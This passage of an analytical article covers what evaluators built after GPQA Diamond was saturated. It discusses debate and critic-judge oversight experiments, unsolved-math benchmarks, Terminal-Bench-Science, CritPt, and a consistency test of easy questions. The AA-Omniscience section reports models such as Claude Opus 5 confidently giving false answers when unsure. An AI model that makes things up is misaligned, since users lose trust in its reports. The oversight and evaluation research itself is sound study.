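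*Sanity Checks* reports a similar weakness in error detectors on four test sets, including GPQA Diamond. Replacing each solution's final answer with the right one, or deleting it, while leaving the reasoning unchanged made several detectors much better or worse at separating good solutions from bad ones, so they had been relying partly on the answer.

Judging arguments would give researchers a little more to study on Diamond. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) contained an error. At that rate, about 30 of GPT-6 Astra's 191 right answers would come with flawed solutions. But most of the 24 errors were harmless, such as a false side remark or a slip that the model later repaired. Only two of the 154 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer, which would mean two or three on Diamond.

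This approach also loses the main advantage of an answer key, which is that applying it takes little time or money. Physicists could label only 174 of the 237 solutions with the resources available. When the physicists and the debating models both named a false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time, so some measured failures to locate errors may reflect disagreement about where the errors are.

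### Tasks that a program can check

Elasky and colleagues looked for test material in 2026 and found that most existing sets were "either saturated or noisily labeled". They chose programming problems, which can be checked by running the code, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose answers must exactly match a hidden grid. Wrong answer keys are much less of a problem with both, and models still made mistakes on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the 120 puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

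One model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. Neither had to defend a position it thought was false. The team compared this form of debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

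Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

Computer-generated logic puzzles can also show why a judge failed. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on such puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Improving the judge would therefore help more on those puzzles than improving the debaters.

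Code and puzzles lack most of what made GPQA useful. A chemist judging a proposed synthesis can't run a program to see whether it is right, and oversight methods matter most where no automatic check exists. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their results transfer to fields without such checks. Testing this would require comparing the critic's and judge's verdicts with answers that specialists trust, on questions that strong models still get wrong.

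## 2026: what rapid saturation is taken to show, and what evaluators built next

Evaluators agree that the best models have saturated GPQA Diamond, but they disagree about what that means. Some take it as a sign that the test served its purpose. Others think that its format is no longer useful, that exam scores were never good evidence of research ability, or that models with high scores still answer easy questions unreliably. Tests built since then provide some evidence on each view.

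### Saturation as a finding

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on Epoch AI's podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He pointed out that GPQA came out before reasoning models and lasted until the winter of 2025, while o1 immediately saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests. He takes a high GPQA score to mean that a model can answer similar self-contained questions that need a specialist. In his view, GPQA was never meant to measure how much that ability helps a working scientist.

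Burnham would find a test useful even if models saturated it on the day of its release, because it would replace a vague impression of progress with a measurement. MirrorCode, a programming test by his colleague Tom Adamczewski, came close to this. A model has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the original to compare outputs. Adamczewski meant the test to be very hard, but models could solve many of the tasks before he released it. One task was to rebuild a converter of about 16,000 lines for Markdown, a text format. He guesses that this would take an engineer several weeks without AI. Models still could not rebuild programs of around 100,000 lines.

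If even instant saturation counts as a success, the clearest failure would be models scoring well on GPQA but much worse on new questions of the same kind. *VeRA* found no such drop on rewritten Diamond questions, although the models it tested averaged only 79%. Problems nobody has solved are a stricter test because their answers can't be in the training data, and models have begun to solve those too.

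The podcast's host worried that a test could take six months and millions of dollars to build and already be saturated when it was released. Burnham suggests publishing a few of the hardest questions early and dropping the project if models solve them. Adamczewski expects tests that still distinguish between models to become more valuable as they get rarer, which could justify spending more on each one.

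### Which part of the old format to give up

Burnham is less optimistic about GPQA's format. In an Epoch AI newsletter, he calls the recipe behind it obsolete and argues that a new test should give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who beat models.

The easiest way to make a test harder seems to be to move beyond text-only questions. Burnham's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models got about 40% right, while people seem to need well under half an hour for the task. Longer tasks can also be harder, but that difficulty may not last. On GraphWalks, which tests whether models can keep track of a very long input, Claude Mythos scored 80% when earlier models had scored below 40%.

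Burnham suggests that answers that are hard to grade be given to judges who already assess human work. At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the official judges graded Google's proofs by the same process they used for the students' proofs. Similar arrangements could cover peer review or short-story contests, if the organisers agreed.

The best evidence against Burnham would be a new test that keeps all four features, costs little, and on which models score poorly. The nearest candidate is HLE-Diamond, which is mostly text and on which the best model scored 68% in October. But its questions come from HLE, which was expensive to build and whose organisers published no expert score. So a test can still use something close to the old format, but not cheaply.

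Evaluators have mostly followed his advice. The table lists four tests that replace some part of the old format. The last three count toward Artificial Analysis' index, and for these the table gives the leaders IT之家 reported when version 5.0 came out in late October 2026.

| Test | Size | What it gives up | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 15 problems in March 2026 | Experts who know the answer | A program checks the solution | Two solved by August |
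| CritPt v2 | 70 physics problems, 40 of them in the index | Short questions without tools | A server checks numbers, formulas and code | GPT-6 Astra leads |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 research tasks | Short answers | Each task has its own tests | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 questions | Guessing without a penalty | Accuracy and false answers count separately | Claude Opus 5.5 leads |

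### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and whose solutions a program can check. Each contributor writes the checking program for their own problem. According to Burnham, the hard part is thinking of suitable problems, and models do not help much with that.

Four models solved the first problem by March 2026, according to El lado del mal's *FrontierMath* (2026): GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The problem concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points sorted into groups that may overlap. Choose any selection of the groups and count the points that lie in exactly one of them. The aim is to use as many points as possible, each in at least one group, without that count ever exceeding a given number n. Mathematicians already knew how to reach k_n points, where

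k_1 = 1 and k_n = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 15 this gives 7 + k_7 + k_8 = 7 + 16 + 20 = 43 points. The models had to write a program that beats k_n by a constant factor, with the improvement already in effect at n = 15, so it had to reach at least 44 points there. For small cases, a checker can simply try every selection of groups. It doesn't need to know the best possible answer.

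A problem like this has no answer key that could be wrong or leak. It may still be within human ability. The mathematician who posed it failed to solve it in 2019, but he thought strong specialists could have done so within months.

Epoch AI had announced a second solution by the start of August, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Two solutions in five months is slow compared with what OpenAI reported on its own lists of problems. That summer, an early version of GPT-6 Astra produced new results on ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them.

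It is unclear how many of the 372 count as solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) calls them all solved, while Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes "solutions and progress". Only 127 came with a computer-checked proof. The success rate is therefore 9.3% if all 372 count and 3.2% if only those 127 do. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof.

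Even a checked proof establishes only the formal statement that someone wrote down, which may differ from the original problem. OpenAI says a single agent solved each problem in one go, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI hasn't published the problems that the model failed, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mathematics it tends to fail at.

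This is still strong evidence that the exam gains were real, at least in mathematics. About five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on school word problems, five points below a group of children aged nine to twelve, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

In September, 28 Fields Medal-winning mathematicians objected in an open letter that testing models on open problems could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. Publishing a solution also makes the problem unreliable for testing later models, which may have seen the solution.

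### Exam scores and research work

HLE's organisers had warned against treating a high score as evidence of research ability. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist who wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, said in SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) that when models do very well on tests made for people, it is tempting to think they are approaching human understanding.

In mathematics, models that do well on exams increasingly do well at research too, which could make the warning look too cautious. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, wrote that in his area the best models are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student". But he was using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work, and he compared his own role to a conductor's. Mathematics also suits models unusually well, because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can often check it.

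Terminal-Bench-Science covers more of science. Researchers at Stanford University lead the project, and scientists contribute tasks from their own work, such as reconstructing an image, calibrating a sensor or fitting a model to data. The model works through a computer's command line and must produce a finished result, which the task's own tests check. The first version includes 70 of the 920 proposed tasks: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, 9 in engineering and 8 in the Earth sciences.

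Five of the models in its launch results also have GPQA Diamond scores from Vals AI.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7% | 3.3% |

The five models score within 3.5 points of each other on Diamond, but Opus 5 completed nine times as many research tasks as Luna. The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, with only the top two swapped. Two unrelated rankings would agree this closely only one time in 24. So Diamond scores may still roughly indicate which model is better at research tasks, but they can't show by how much.

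The scores are low partly because reviewers rejected tasks that leading models already solved easily, much as HLE's filter did, so the 30% doesn't measure the share of scientists' computer work a model could do. Scores have risen quickly. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63% in Artificial Analysis' tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%, while the earlier Kimi K3 scored 7.1% at launch. The scores come from different testers, but with 70 tasks the standard error is at most six points, so noise can't explain gains of this size. At this rate, the set could saturate much sooner than GPQA did.

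All 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science run on a computer, so none tests laboratory bench work. People also chose the questions and specified what counts as success. The benchmark's team sees models as assistants and expects scientists to keep defining questions and interpreting results.

CritPt, a physics test by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, comes closer to a traditional exam. Each problem is a multi-part, research-level challenge whose answer is a number, a formula or a short program. When Artificial Analysis added the first version to its index in January 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 11.6%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Both models had scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, so a model could score high there and still fail about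 90% of CritPt's problems.

In the revised version of CritPt, Artificial Analysis lets models run code on a computer without internet access. Its index uses only a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems, probably because leading models had begun to solve many of the others. IT之家 names GPT-6 Astra as the leader on this subset but gives no score, so the rate of progress on CritPt is harder to judge than on Terminal-Bench-Science. Even with a score, the change of version would complicate any comparison with January's 11.6%.

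Adamczewski's broader reason for doubting what exam scores show, he said on the podcast, is that when models reached 50% on GPQA-style questions, the effects on the economy and society were much smaller than he would have predicted in 2020. He suspects that long, messy tasks are inherently hard to turn into a test. Burnham replied that the huge investment in AI and the growing revenue from customers are large effects. Revenue is the better evidence, since investors may have been reacting to the test scores.

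### Questions that penalise false answers

AA-Omniscience penalizes guessing, unlike GPQA. Its 3,000 questions cover facts from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Models get no answer options or tools, and they can say that they don't know. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions private and gives accuracy on them a 10% weight in its index. Another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it should have said that it didn't know.

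The two parts can move in opposite directions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. It answered more often when it was unsure. If the 7 points are a gain in accuracy, the two changes would cancel exactly under the weights Artificial Analysis adopted in October (7 × 0.10 = 14 × 0.05), whereas a score like GPQA's would have recorded only the improvement.

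Opus 5 also scored 53% on HLE in July, so a model can answer about half of a very hard exam and still often make things up. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 led AA-Omniscience in late October, but IT之家 doesn't give its hallucination rate.

AA-Omniscience keeps most of GPQA's format, with short text questions that are easy to grade. These questions mostly test recall, and Burnham was writing about tests of reasoning, so AA-Omniscience isn't a counterexample to his claim.

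### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of 544 prompts that need no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that hard tests measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

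The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single answers right and passing 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

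GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, gave at least one wrong answer in nearly 8% of the families, but only 2.2% of its answers were wrong. Faisal misreads the family score in writing that the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. The model's errors must be concentrated in a few families, because with a 2.2% chance of error on every attempt it would pass only 70% of them (0.978¹⁶), and it passed 92.4%. In the roughly ten families it failed, it got an average of about 4.6 of the 16 answers wrong. It seems to have specific weak spots and to be very consistent elsewhere.

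Many of those weak spots are probably visual. Across the models, Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. GPQA Diamond has no such tasks, so poor visual perception wouldn't have lowered a model's score there.

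These results would be less worrying if people were no more consistent. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below GPT-6.2 Astra, even though each original question in the final set had been answered correctly by at least three of four raters. A person with that accuracy whose errors were random would pass only about 21% of the families (0.908¹⁶). People probably aren't that inconsistent, since some questions are harder for everyone, but the single-attempt scores aren't evidence that they would all pass the stricter test.

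Question selection also biased the results against the models. At least one of five models, including a small and cheap one, had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is much weaker than HLE's. If all five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it would still pass about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). But the filter favours questions that models answer inconsistently, so the results don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

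Meincke and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-4o on Diamond showed the same problem at the expert level. Artificial Analysis has since added consistency to its testing. Its Decision Index includes a test of whether a model makes the same choice when the options are reordered or reworded. The index also reuses HLE's multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline.

How much small lapses matter depends on whether they get corrected in longer tasks. Rojas notes that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. With 97% accuracy per step and no error correction, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half at 23 steps. Burnham expects models to catch many of their own mistakes in larger tasks, and he thinks trick questions have limited practical importance. He notes that models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench,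 a test of common-sense questions, in about a year and a half.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately used single questions without tools, so their results can't show whether Burnham is right. Evaluators could test this by planting steps like these in long tasks and counting how many of the mistakes a model notices and fixes before it finishes.
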